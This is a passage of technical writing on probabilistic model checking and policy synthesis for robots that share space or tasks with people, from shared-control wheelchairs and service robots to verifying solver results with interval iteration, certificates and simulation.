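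PET2 can also skip parts of a game by simulating runs to find the states that good play is likely to reach and concentrating its calculations there. This addresses a problem Junges and colleagues noticed, that the software computed a policy for the full state space although the robot would visit only a fraction of it. The 2024 comparison used an earlier version of the tool that did not yet do this for games, so its results do not show how much the method would help on the sidewalk.

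### Blending the person's commands with the robot's

In shared control, the person and the software steer the same machine, so the joint model does not need separate positions for them. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) studies a wheelchair that has to cross a room without hitting a moving vacuum cleaner. The person gives commands through an imperfect interface, and the software blends them with its own.

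Both sets of commands are policies that choose at random. If h(s, a) is the probability that the person chooses action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the same for the assistance software, the wheelchair's policy is

w(s, a) = b(s) × h(s, a) + (1 − b(s)) × r(s, a)

The weight b(s) lies between 0 and 1 and is low in states where the person's commands are likely to lead to a collision. Handing control back and forth, as in the surveillance drone study, is the special case in which b(s) is either 0 or 1 in every state.

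Cubuktepe and colleagues assume that people want to keep as much control as possible, so they look for the policy w that meets the specification while staying as close as possible to h. They measure the distance as the largest difference between the probabilities of any action in any state under w and h. The software tries a maximum difference of 0.5 and uses linear programming to check whether any policy that close to h meets the specification. If so, it tries 0.25, otherwise 0.75, and it continues halving the interval. Ten checks determine the smallest possible difference to within 0.001.

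The software then works out r from w, h and b. Suppose the person chooses "up" with probability 0.5 in some state and the wheelchair should do so with probability 0.47. With a weight of 0.9 on the person, the assistance has to choose "up" with probability (0.47 − 0.45)/0.1 = 0.2. With a weight of 0.95, the result would be −0.1, which is not a valid probability. The designer therefore has to give the assistance enough weight to make the correction.

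Five people steered the wheelchair in a simulation, and the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a policy for each of them. On an 8×8 grid with 2,304 states, one participant's policy reached the target safely with probability 0.546, below the specified minimum of 0.7. A maximum difference of 0.03 was enough to meet the specification, compared with 0.15 for the researchers' earlier method. Such small corrections can be enough because they apply in every state the wheelchair passes through. The computation took 31 seconds on this grid and 28 minutes on a 20×20 grid with 40,000 states.

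A stricter specification may require the software to take over more of the steering. In a second experiment, three people directed a simulated drone between three regions while avoiding enemy aircraft and restricted zones. When the specification required a success probability of 0.7 and an average time of at most 80 steps to the next region, the maximum difference was 0.054. Raising the probability to 0.9 and lowering the average time to at most 20 steps increased the maximum difference to 0.598, so in some states the drone would depart considerably from the operator's commands.

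These guarantees depend on the person giving commands in the same way once the assistance is on, a limitation that Cubuktepe and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who feels the wheelchair drift right may steer further left to compensate, in which case the policy h would no longer describe their behaviour. The model has no open choices that could cover such a reaction.

### Robot arms that share a table with people

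A person who handles the same objects as a robot arm can change the task as well as collide with the arm. In *Finite-Horizon Synthesis for Probabilistic Manipulation Domains*, Wells, Kingston and colleagues consider an arm that builds an arch out of blocks while a person moves some of them. A state records where each block is. The person's behaviour is fully probabilistic, so the joint model is an MDP.

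This model has no turn flag. In this model, the person is faster than the robot and can interrupt it, and a single transition combines both movements. If the person does nothing, the outcome of the robot's action determines the next state. Otherwise the person's movement determines it, and the robot consults its policy again. In one example, the person does nothing with probability 0.4 and the robot grasps a block successfully with probability 0.9. The grasp succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and fails with probability 0.04. With the remaining probability of 0.6, the person moves something first.

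Planning for the expected case allows the robot to rely on help. In one experiment it began by picking up the block that belonged on top of the arch, because the model predicted that the person would put the supports in place. The plan had an 80 per cent chance of success. If the person did not help, the robot would have to put the block down and place a support itself. A worst-case planner, which ignores probabilities and accepts only plans that always succeed, would have found no plan. Wells and colleagues ran their method on a real arm, but they assumed the probabilities for the person's behaviour, and modelling people was not their aim.

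The experiments also show how much compression depends on the way the modeller describes the states. Wells and colleagues encoded the same tasks in three ways:

| What the encoding records | 4 blocks | 5 blocks | 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single number for each state | 122 s | over 20 hours | over 20 hours |
| The location of each block | 1.4 s | 15 s | 521 s |
| The number of blocks at each location | 1.1 s | 8 s | 228 s |

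Numbering the states one after another makes it hard for a decision diagram to exploit the repetition among them. With the second encoding, planning the six-block task took about 520 seconds. A worst-case planner that allowed the person at most three moves took 660 seconds, so adding probabilities did not make planning slower in this comparison.

In *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (2024), Muvvala, Wells and colleagues model this kind of task as a game. They argue that people pursue their own goals, which fixed probabilities cannot represent. But a person who may do anything can undo the robot's moves indefinitely, much as the unrestricted drone operator could block a mission. Earlier worst-case planners avoided this by limiting the total number of interventions. With a limit of 30, the robot would assume after the thirtieth that the person would not intervene again,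 although someone who has intervened that often seems more likely than most to do so.

The researchers tried two alternatives. The first limits how many moves the person may make for each robot move. Even with one move each, the person can undo everything, so the robot still cannot guarantee completion. The second adds a 5 per cent chance at every state that the person stops intervening for good. If this chance arises once per turn, the person stops after 20 turns on average. The 5 per cent serves the same purpose as the delegation probability in the drone study, but it is an assumption, and a real person may start intervening again.

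When the researchers used PRISM's own language, building the model took longer than solving it, as in the sidewalk study, and they could handle at most three objects and eight locations. They then wrote a script that generates the list of transitions directly, which was about 100 times faster. With five objects, nine locations and one move each, the game had 2.3 million states and 16 million transitions, and took 90 seconds to build and 11 minutes to solve. With ten locations, the script ran out of memory.

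A real robot arm also played tic-tac-toe against a person. The model allowed for either player accidentally putting a marker in a neighbouring cell. The robot's style of play depended on the specification. When it maximised its own probability of winning, it preferred crowded parts of the board, where its marker had fewer free cells to land in by mistake. When it minimised the person's probability of winning, it left free cells around the person's best next move so that the person was more likely to miss.

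## Planning several tasks at once

The sidewalk robot's only task was to get across safely. A robot in an office or a care home usually has a list of tasks, and some may turn out to be impossible, for example because someone has closed a door. A model checker can treat the whole list as one specification and compute one policy for it.

### From a list of tasks to an automaton

Suppose a robot has to visit rooms B and C in either order without entering room A. In LTL, the mission is

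`(¬A U B) ∧ (¬A U C)`

The robot must stay out of A until it has visited both rooms, which completes the mission. *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) uses a formula of this form as an example. Its method covers missions that a robot can complete in a finite time, which are expressed in a part of the logic called co-safe LTL. The method does not cover a permanent ban such as `G ¬A`, because the robot could always break the ban later.

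The software translates the formula into a finite automaton, which keeps track of how much of the mission the robot has completed:

| Progress so far | Robot enters B | Robot enters C | Robot enters A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing visited | B visited | C visited | Failed |
| B visited | B visited | Done | Failed |
| C visited | Done | C visited | Failed |
| Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

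The software then forms the product of the automaton and the MDP. Each state of the product pairs a state of the MDP with a state of the automaton, and each move of the robot updates both. To complete the mission, the robot only has to reach a state marked "done", which is a reachability problem that ordinary value iteration can solve. The automaton's state serves as the policy's memory of which rooms the robot has visited.

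On a map with 30 locations, this product has at most 30 × 5 = 150 states. With n rooms to visit and one to avoid, the automaton needs 2ⁿ + 1 states, one for each possible set of visited rooms and one for failure. Six rooms need 65 automaton states and up to 1,950 product states, and ten rooms need 1,025 and up to 30,750. The automaton grows this quickly because the robot can visit the rooms in any order. If the order were fixed, the automaton would only have to count the visits, and six rooms would need eight states.

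The building can add more states than the tasks do. In the simulated office that Lacerda and colleagues used for their tests, each room has a door that may be open, closed or not yet checked, so six doors have 3⁶ = 729 combinations.

### Trade-offs between objectives

Chen, Boggess and colleagues give a small example of competing objectives in *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*. A rescue robot has to take a short route to a victim while passing as few fires as possible. One route has an expected distance of 6.7 road blocks and an expected risk of 1.1, measured in fire zones. A safer route has an expected distance of 8.9 blocks and no risk. A third route is shorter than both but riskier.

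A weighted sum combines the two objectives into a single value to minimise. If distance has weight w and risk has weight 1 − w, the sum is 6.7w + 1.1(1 − w) for the 6.7-block route and 8.9w for the safe route. The two sums are equal at w = 1/3, and the safe route has the lower sum for any smaller w.

Software can trace the whole Pareto curve by solving such problems repeatedly. It takes two points already found and chooses weights that give both the same weighted sum. If another policy has a lower sum with these weights, that policy gives a new point on the curve. Otherwise, the straight line between the two points is part of the curve. The curves for the surveillance drone and the sidewalk robot are of the same kind.

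A designer who knows how much risk is acceptable can instead set a limit on it and minimise the distance. Suppose the limit is an average of 0.5 fire zones per mission. The best policy then takes the 6.7-block route with probability 0.45 and the safe route otherwise, for an average distance of 7.9 blocks. The robot still drives past a fire in 45 per cent of missions, because the limit applies to the average and not to each mission. If no policy can meet the limit, the software returns none.

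Lacerda and colleagues wanted their robots to do as much as possible even when they could not finish a mission. They therefore rank three objectives:

1. Maximise the probability of completing the whole mission.
2. Maximise the expected progress, so that the robot carries on with the remaining tasks if one becomes impossible.
3. Minimise the expected time.

Progress is the reduction in the distance to "done" in the automaton. In the example with rooms B and C, the distance is 2 at the start and 1 after either visit, so each room counts equally. The algorithm, nested value iteration, stores a value for each objective in every state. It compares actions by their probability of success, then by progress if they tie, and then by time if they tie again. Time has to come last because a robot that minimised only the time until no further progress was possible might make the mission impossible as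 quickly as it could.

In one test, the simulated robot had to visit three rooms while avoiding a spot that could represent a fire exit. Each door was open with probability 0.9. The direct route took the robot to the forbidden spot with probability 0.2, so under the computed policy it took a detour. The robot's probability of completing the mission was 0.9³ = 0.729, compared with 0.8 × 0.729 ≈ 0.58 if it had started along the direct route.

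The mission took 17.3 seconds on average, or 18.3 when the robot succeeded and 14.6 when it failed. Failed missions were shorter because a closed door left the robot with less to do. Under a policy that only maximised the probability of success, the robot would have stopped at the first closed door.

One drawback of strict ranking is that a gain of 0.001 in the probability of success outweighs any delay. Another is that the robot can never break a minor rule to complete an important task. Lacerda and colleagues compared their method with one that allows this by penalising the robot for each part of the mission it ignores. That method needed a much larger model, and their implementation of it ran out of memory when the robot had five rooms to visit.

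### Service robots in offices and a care home

Lacerda and colleagues developed their method for STRANDS, a European project that ran mobile robots for weeks at a time in places where people live and work. The robots moved between locations marked on a map and recorded after each move whether they had arrived and how long it had taken. Software searched these records for daily and other regular patterns, then used them to predict success probabilities and travel times for a given time of day.

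For example, a robot crossing a stretch of corridor near a staff kitchen at nine in the morning might get through with probability 0.7, end up at a neighbouring location with probability 0.2 and get stuck with probability 0.1, taking 8.5 seconds per attempt on average. At lunchtime, when the area is more crowded, the probability of getting stuck might rise to 0.4 and the average time to 12 seconds. The software builds an MDP from the predictions for the time of the task and computes a policy for that MDP, so the robot may take a different route for the same task at noon.

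This very simple human model represents only people's average effect on the robot's travel times and chances of success, and it needs no theory of how people decide where to walk. But it cannot represent a particular person standing in the corridor now, and it leaves collision avoidance to the robot's lower-level navigation software.

A robot that learns from its own trips may also keep avoiding a corridor after an obstruction has gone, because it collects no new data there once a few failures have led it to stay away. The project's scheduler deliberately included visits with uncertain outcomes when solving a related problem, choosing where and when to offer information to people.

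Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016), in *The STRANDS Project*, report on two deployments in a care home in Vienna and two in the offices of a security company in England:

| | Care 2014 | Security 2014 | Care 2015 | Security 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 27.9 km | 20.6 km | 23.4 km | 44.3 km |
| Tasks completed | 1,985 | 963 | 865 | 4,631 |
| Longest run | 7 days | 7 days | 15 days | 28 days |
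| Share of permitted time spent on tasks | 39% | 18% | 54% | 51% |

A run ended when the robot had a failure it could not recover from or needed unplanned help from an expert. Altogether the robots operated for 104 days, covered 116 kilometres and completed 8,444 tasks. Lacerda and colleagues say the deployments that used their MDP model, in the project's later years, totalled more than eight months.

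The robots also depended on people when they got stuck. If something pressed a robot's bumper, the motors cut out and the robot had to ask someone nearby to push it clear. In the 2015 deployments, 177 of 325 recovery attempts from this problem succeeded, as did 900 of 2,288 attempts across all navigation failures. An attempt counted as successful if no other failure followed within a minute or a metre.

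These results show that robots can use such policies for weeks in ordinary buildings, but not how much the policies contributed. Hawes and colleagues attribute most of the failures in 2014 to unreliable software, which they improved for 2015. They had no comparison robot that planned its routes without learned probabilities. Neither they nor Lacerda and colleagues compare the computed success probabilities with how often the robots succeeded.

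A robot delivered objects in an area of more than 2,000 square metres at a research centre in Milton Keynes. Its map had 94 locations, and the area had four doors that someone had to hold open. The robot collected an object from the sender and took it to the recipient, or brought it back if the recipient did not take it. The specification then required the robot to go to one of several waiting places so that it would not stand awkwardly beside the person.

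The MDP for this task had 10,976 states, and its product with the automaton had 16,672. Building the model, computing the policy and converting it for the robot took less than seven seconds in total, fast enough to do before each delivery.

### Dividing tasks among several robots

With several robots, the tasks also have to be divided among them. The simplest method is to assign the tasks first and then plan for each robot separately, but the assignment then ignores anything discovered only during planning, such as a route that is unreliable at a certain time of day. Faruq, Lacerda and colleagues assign the tasks and plan how to do them in a single computation in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty*.

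A full joint model records the positions of all the robots at once, so with two robots, 30 locations and m tasks, it has 30 × 30 × 2ᵐ states. Faruq and colleagues consider the robots one after another. Their model covers one robot until it has completed some of the tasks, then switches to the next robot, which starts from its own initial position. The list of completed tasks carries over. This model has only 2 × 30 × 2ᵐ states, because the numbers of positions are added instead of multiplied.

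For nine tasks, the sequential model had 30,720 states and the whole computation took 4.4 seconds. The joint model had 460,800 states and took 3,218 seconds, and the probability of completing the mission was the same. The sequential model's advantage grows quickly with the number of robots. With eight robots on this map, it has 240 combinations of robot and location, while the joint model has 30⁸, or about 656 billion, combinations of positions. Both models contain the factor 2ᵐ, so each extra task doubles their size.

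In reality the robots work at the same time, so a robot cannot wait to see what the others have completed. The method avoids this problem by assuming that every action either works as intended or disables the robot. If a robot breaks down, the software reassigns its remaining tasks. It computes plans for the most probable breakdowns first, so a user who stops the computation early still has plans for those.

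The method also assumes that the tasks are independent and that the robots never obstruct each other. That may be reasonable for two robots in a large building, but not for a robot and a person in the same corridor. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) leaves the tasks implicit in the specification instead of listing them separately.

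### Dividing tasks between people and robots

In *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2025) plan the work of two people and two robots in a Portuguese vineyard. Only people can harvest grapes and only robots can monitor the vines, but either can photograph leaves to identify the grape variety. Photographing counts as 5 units of fatigue for a person or 1 unit of battery use for a robot. A photograph succeeds with probability 0.99 for a person and 0.97 for a robot, and either can try again if it fails. The mission must succeed with probability at least 0.95, and no two of the four may be in the same place at once.

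The planner works in three stages:

1. A conventional planner ignores the probabilities and finds a sequence of movements and tasks that keeps the total distance short.
2. The software adds the success probabilities and costs. The result is a Markov chain in which the permitted number of retries for each task is still undecided.
3. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates found so far, proposes numbers of retries. PRISM computes the success probability and expected cost of each proposal, and the software keeps the best trade-offs.

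Since the first stage has already decided who does what and in which order, the model checker has far fewer possibilities to examine:

| Mission | States in the full MDP | States in the Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tasks, 1 person, 1 robot | 35,081 | 14 |
| 2 tasks, 1 person, 1 robot, more retries | 134,581 | 36 |
| 3 tasks, 2 people, 2 robots | 270 million | 398 |
| 10 tasks, 2 people, 2 robots | out of memory | 1.8 million |

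PRISM could build the 270-million-state MDP but not solve it in the time allowed. The hybrid planner planned the ten-task mission in about 130 seconds. But when Vázquez and colleagues placed tasks at random and used a more thorough search, a typical run took about 80 minutes for ten tasks and 97 hours for thirteen.

The smaller model leads to worse plans. In both missions where the researchers could compute the true Pareto curve, the curve contained better solutions than the hybrid planner found. For the smallest mission, the planner considered only a plan in which the robot does everything, and missed the more reliable but more expensive option of using the person.

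The plan printed for the ten-task mission shows how this happens. One worker does all the harvesting and takes all three photographs, while the second worker and the second robot do nothing, which is a poor division of labour for a mission that is supposed to limit fatigue. The active robot later drives through a place where the worker has taken a photograph at a cost of 5, although the robot could have taken it at a cost of 1 with no detour. The first stage does not account for this difference because it minimises only distance, and the later stages can change only the number of retries.

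The planner can also adapt during the mission. If a task fails and the current plan permits no further attempt, the planner looks for a stored plan that does. If someone's success probability changes but the person is still reliable enough for the job, it keeps the order of the tasks and repeats only the search for retries. Otherwise it starts again. In the demonstration, a tired worker's probability of taking a good photograph drops from 0.99 to 0.89, and a later increase in the required minimum to 0.9 forces a completely new plan. The worker also fails twice at harvesting, although the model rules this out by giving harvesting a success probability of 1.

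People in this model follow the plan and differ from robots only in their costs, abilities and probabilities. Vázquez and colleagues leave it to future work to let people reject a plan, although a worker given the plan described above would have good reason to reject it.

### When people are unsure what they want

All these methods require someone to decide how much each objective matters. People often find it hard to express this as a numerical weight, and different ways of asking can produce different answers. Chen and colleagues therefore use a range of values for each weight.

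For the rescue robot, suppose the weight on distance is between 0.2 and 0.7 and the weight on risk is between 0.5 and 0.9. The weights add up to 1, so the weight on distance can be at most 0.5. The 6.7-block route is best when that weight is above 1/3 and the safe route is best when it is below 1/3, so both are reasonable choices for this person.

The software combines such choices in a permissive policy, which may allow several actions in the same state. The robot's expected distance must stay between 6.7 and 8.9, and its expected risk between 0 and 1.1, whichever allowed actions it takes. The optimisation problem has a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state, and the software looks for a solution that forbids as few actions as possible. If fire blocks one permitted road, the robot can take another without computing a new policy.

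However, the limits apply to distance and risk separately. A policy with a distance of 8.9 and a risk of 1.1 would satisfy both limits, even though it would be as long as the safe route and as risky as the shorter one. The guarantee therefore does not rule out poor compromises.

On a version of the surveillance drone model with 113,901 states, the computation took 15 seconds with narrow ranges and 44 seconds with wide ones. The resulting policy left a choice in one state with the narrow ranges and in 5,996 states with the wide ones. The computation did not finish within an hour on a smaller model of cooperating sensors, with 12,475 states, so size is not the only difficulty.

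Chen and colleagues also tested the policies in an online study with 100 people. The participants saw a grid map on which a robot had to reach a destination by a short route, avoid risk and collect packages. They stated their preferences by entering weights, rating each objective, comparing pairs of objectives and comparing pairs of routes. The software combined the four answers into ranges and computed routes for three maps.

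For each map, participants first chose between a route based on their stated preferences and an arbitrary one, without knowing which was which. They chose the route based on their preferences 63 per cent of the time, which is clearly better than chance. When they chose the arbitrary route, either the weights had missed something that mattered to them or the routes were hard to judge.

The participants then compared a single route with a permissive policy, drawn as a map with several possible routes. They found the permissive policy more informative 71 per cent of the time and more satisfying 56 per cent. They were almost evenly divided on which they liked better, and the reported test statistic corresponds to about 153 of 300 choices for the permissive policy.

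The result for satisfaction is weak. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.038), and the test treated the 300 answers as independent although each person gave three. The participants also judged drawings on a screen, and someone who shares a corridor with a robot might care more about predicting its route, which is harder if the policy permits several routes.

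## Checking the policy and its probability

A model checker returns a policy and a probability, and either can be wrong even if people behave as the model assumes. The solver may stop too early, the model file may contain a typo, or the robot's code may not follow the computed policy. Designers can catch most of these mistakes with a few checks, starting with the easiest.

### Fixing the policy and verifying it again

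Once the designer fixes the robot's policy, an MDP becomes a Markov chain, and a stochastic game becomes an MDP whose only remaining choices are the person's. The designer can run the model checker on the resulting model and compare the probability with the one originally computed for the policy. At the doorway with three steps left, the policy is to wait up to twice while the person stays, then go. In the resulting chain, the robot succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95, which agrees with value iteration.

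The same chain also gives quantities that were not used to choose the policy, such as the robot's average number of steps, which is 2.5. In their fruit-picking game, Volk and colleagues fixed the policy with the best chance of winning and then computed the probability that it collects all the cherries before the raven arrives. This was 0.77, compared with 0.91 for a policy designed to collect cherries. A robot's designer might similarly compute how often a policy chosen for speed brings the robot within one cell of a person.

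A second tool helps reveal programming errors in the first, but both can give the same wrong answer if they use the same method. According to *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), PRISM and Storm both used value iteration by default at the time. The second tool is a better check if it uses a different method, such as policy iteration with exact fractions.

Fewer tools are available for games. Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games*, note that Storm can read stochastic games but not solve them. Fixing the robot's policy turns the game into an MDP, which Storm can solve. The lowest success probability over all the person's choices is the policy's guarantee. This check doesn't show whether a better policy exists, but a safety argument needs only the guarantee for the policy the robot will use.

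### Value iteration that stops too early

Suppose a robot checks a doorway many times a second. At each check it gets through with probability 0.0005, fails with probability 0.0005 and otherwise stays where it is. Success and failure are equally likely, so the true probability of success is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0, and its first update gives 0.0005. If the software stops as soon as a value changes by less than 0.001, it stops after this update and reports 0.0005.

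A smaller threshold reduces the error but can still leave it much larger than the threshold. In this example the remaining error is always 999 times the last change. With a threshold of one in a million, the software stops after about 6,200 updates and reports 0.499, which is off by 0.001. The factor can be much larger in other models, and it can't be determined from the last change alone.

Loose settings can also matter in ordinary models. When Volk and colleagues relaxed Storm's precision from 0.000001 to 0.1, the probability of winning the fruit game fell from 0.63 to 0.58.

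Interval iteration solves the problem by computing two sequences, one from below and one from above. The lower sequence starts at 0 and the upper one at 1, except in states where the outcome is already certain. Both use the same update, and the true value always lies between them:

| Updates | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 |
| 1,000 | 0.316 | 0.684 |
| 3,000 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
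| 6,905 | 0.4995 | 0.5005 |

The software stops when the gap is small enough. In this example, it reaches a gap of 0.001 after 6,905 updates. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) proves a general limit on the number of updates, which is 13,813 for this example. The limit grows extremely fast with the number of steps a task takes. If a robot may need 20 steps and the smallest probability in the model is 0.1, the limit exceeds 10²² updates, although the method is usually much faster in practice.

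The upper sequence can get stuck above the true value if the robot can postpone its decision forever. Suppose it can move freely between two waiting places, and from one of them it can go through a door with success probability 0.8. The true value is 0.8 for both places, but both start with an upper bound of 1. At each update, each place keeps that bound because the robot could move to the other.

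A set of states in which the robot can stay forever in this way is called an end component. In an MDP, the software merges these states into one before it starts and deletes the moves between them. The door is then the only option left, so the upper bound drops to 0.8. The method in *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) instead runs ordinary value iteration first, guesses an upper bound from the result and tests whether the guess is valid, which may take many attempts in difficult cases.

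Merging states can give wrong results in a game. Suppose a person at a junction directs the robot to the left or right door, and at either door the robot can go through or return to the junction. Going through succeeds with probability 0.6 at the left door and 0.9 at the right. A person who works against the robot always sends it left, so the robot's best probability of success is 0.6 from the junction or the left door and 0.9 from the right door. Merging all three states would give 0.9 for each of them.

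The correct grouping depends on which door is worse, but during the computation the software has only bounds for the two doors. *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues, 2018) solved this problem with an algorithm that works on the original game and adjusts the upper bounds as it learns more. The algorithm gave value iteration on stochastic games its first reliable stopping rule. In the paper's tests, the extra work was either negligible or offset by a version that skips unimportant parts of the game.

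Their rule covers the probability of reaching a goal. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2023) extended the approach to total costs and long-run averages. A designer needs the total-cost extension to get reliable bounds on quantities such as the surveillance drone's expected flight time. None of this is necessary when there is a fixed deadline, as in the sidewalk example.

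### Rounding errors and verified solvers

Computers store most fractions only approximately. If rounding pushes a lower bound slightly too high, the true value may no longer lie between the two bounds. Kohlen and colleagues prevent this by always rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up.

They also proved their program correct with Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The proof runs from the definition of an MDP to low-level code. They built this code into an existing model checker and found its speed competitive. The proof guarantees that the true value lies between the two bounds, but not that the bounds converge, because rounding can prevent this.

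This effort is worthwhile because ordinary testing can easily miss rare errors like those they list in earlier work. The published pseudocode for another reliable version of value iteration has a small omission that matters for only one of the 78 models in a standard collection, and one tool's implementation of interval iteration for expected costs never finishes on some inputs.

### Certificates that a separate program can check

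Designers don't have to trust the solver if it also produces a certificate, which is a list of numbers that a much simpler program can use to confirm the result. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) give such certificates for success probabilities and expected costs in any finite MDP.

To check an upper bound, the program applies the update rule once. The bound is valid if no value rises. In the example with the true value of 0.5, the rule turns a claimed value x into 0.0005 + 0.999x:

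| Claimed upper bound | After one update | Valid certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0009995 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.4001 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.5999 | Yes |

The check immediately exposes the wrong answer of 0.0005 if someone presents it as an upper bound, without repeating thousands of updates.

For a lower bound, no value may fall, but this condition is not enough. Suppose a robot waits beside a door that never opens. The claim that it gets through with probability 1 would meet the condition, because waiting leads back to a state with the same claimed value. The certificate therefore also gives each state a limit on its distance from the goal, and the program checks that the robot can get closer. No finite limit works for the robot at the closed door, so the program rejects the claim.

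Chatterjee and colleagues extended Storm to produce certificates and wrote a separate checker, whose core they verified in Isabelle/HOL. With a limit of 15 minutes per problem, Storm solved and certified 396 of 447 test problems using at least one of two methods. Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as the ordinary computation with exact arithmetic, and 1.5 to 4 times as long with interval iteration. The checker usually needed less than 30 seconds for a model with a million states, but Storm usually ran out of time producing certificates for models with more than 10 million states.

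These certificates apply to MDPs, but a designer can also use them for a game by first fixing the robot's policy. The certificate then confirms the lowest success probability the person's choices can cause. Baier and colleagues certify games directly. Their certificates prove that the robot stays in a safe region with at least a given probability, whatever the other player does. Each certificate covers many policies, so the robot can change its plan while running without losing the guarantee. They have only a prototype so far.

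Other certificates cover several objectives at once, such as the sidewalk robot's two deadlines. In *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), the checker only has to test whether the certificate's numbers satisfy a set of linear inequalities. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adapts an existing algorithm so that it returns such a certificate with its answer.

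A certificate confirms the result for the list of states and transitions the checker receives. Chatterjee and colleagues did not verify the step that builds this list from the designer's model file, and no solver can determine whether the file describes what the designer intended.

### Errors in the model file

The surveillance drone offers a real example. The game file on PRISM's website contains this line for a tired operator with a high workload:

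`accu_load2*fd:(s'=1) + (1-accu_load2*fd):(s'=1)`

Both outcomes are `s'=1`, a good picture, so the tired operator never produces a bad one when the workload is high. The second `s'=1` is almost certainly a typing error, because the same line in the MDP code on PRISM's page about the drone has `s'=2`, a bad picture, as its second outcome, and so do the other three picture-quality lines in the game file.

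The error removes most of the effect of fatigue. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 and a discount of 0.7, a tired operator should get a good picture with probability 0.595 on average. In the published game the probability is 0.815, close to the 0.85 for a rested operator, so the expected delay at each waypoint is about 2.3 time units instead of 6.8. It is unknown whether Feng and colleagues used this version of the file for their published results. The error affects only missions long enough for the operator to become tired.

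Checking the solver would not find this mistake, because the two probabilities add up to 1, the file is valid, and a second tool would compute the same wrong answer. The designer has to test whether the model behaves sensibly, and trying extreme values is often the quickest way. For example, if the discount is 0 and the operator gets tired after the first picture, no later picture can be good, so the drone should get stuck at the next waypoint it visits, but in the published game it can carry on.

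Another simple test is to change one number and predict whether the result will rise or fall. Lower accuracy should never shorten a mission, and an extra person should never make a corridor safer unless people help the robot. Volk and colleagues also recommend looking at drawings of the model and at simulated runs before model checking. Two arrows that both lead to "good picture" would be easy to spot in a drawing of a small part of the drone game.

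The specification needs to be checked in the same way. A designer can write a few short runs, decide which ones should count as successes, and see whether the formula accepts exactly those runs. The patrol robot's formula banned zone 3 only until the robot reached zone 1, and one run through zone 3 afterwards would have revealed the mistake.

### Estimating the probability by simulation

In statistical model checking, software simulates the model many times and counts how often the robot succeeds. Because this uses different code from the solver, it is a good independent check. The number of runs follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the ranges for observed behaviour. For an error of at most ε, except with probability δ, the number of independent runs n must satisfy

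n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 18,445 runs. The number does not depend on the size of the model, so simulation remains possible when a model is too large to solve. But making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs, or about 1.8 million for ε = 0.001.

This makes rare events hard to estimate. If a policy leads to a collision once in 100,000 crossings, there is an 83 per cent chance that 18,445 runs contain no collision. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the collision probability is below one in a million, the software needs about three million runs without a collision. A solver that works through all the states avoids this problem because it calculates small probabilities in the same way as large ones.

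Open choices are a more basic problem, because a simulator has to pick an option each time and the model doesn't specify how often to pick each one. In the doorway game with three steps, a simulator that tosses a coin for each of the person's choices estimates the success probability at about 0.95, however many runs it makes, although the guaranteed value is 0.8. The designer can avoid this by taking the person's worst-case policy from the game solver and simulating the robot against it.

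In their 2025 survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues say that statistical model checking works particularly well for models without open choices and requirements with a time limit. Both conditions are met when the robot has a fixed policy and a deadline, and the human model is fully probabilistic.

Simulating the same model tests only the computation. To test the simplifications in the model, the designer needs a more detailed simulator in which, for example, the person and robot on the sidewalk move at the same time and in any direction. If the success probability there is much lower, the model probably misses some collisions because of its grid or turn-taking. The comparison still depends on the simulator's assumptions about people.

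### From the computed policy to the robot's code

A policy is usually a long table that assigns an action to every state. The robot's code has to work out the current state from its sensors, look up the action and carry it out at the right time, and each step can introduce errors.

Storm numbers the available choices separately in each state, as Volk and colleagues explain. Choice 1 in the table may therefore mean "wait" in one state and "go" in another, and a program that treats the numbers as fixed names for actions would send the wrong commands.

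Timing can also change the policy's effect. Suppose one step in the doorway model lasts a second, but the robot's code looks up an action ten times a second and counts each lookup as a step. A robot with three steps then goes after 0.2 seconds, when the person has had little time to leave. Its success probability is about 0.83 instead of 0.95, although every entry in the table is correct.

Because the table is finite, an engineer can run the finished code on every state and compare its actions with the table. At a million lookups a second, the 16 million states of the largest 8×8 sidewalk game would take 16 seconds. The engineer can also put the code's actions back into the model as a fixed policy and verify the requirement again. This second check takes into account any changes programmers made to the code, such as an extra rule to stop when the battery is low.

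The software that works out the state from the sensor readings needs physical tests. Engineers can place the robot and a person or dummy at known positions and record how often the software identifies the right state. If errors are common, the model should include them as probabilities. The code also needs a safe response to situations that match no state in the table, and the computed probability accounts for that response only if the model includes it.

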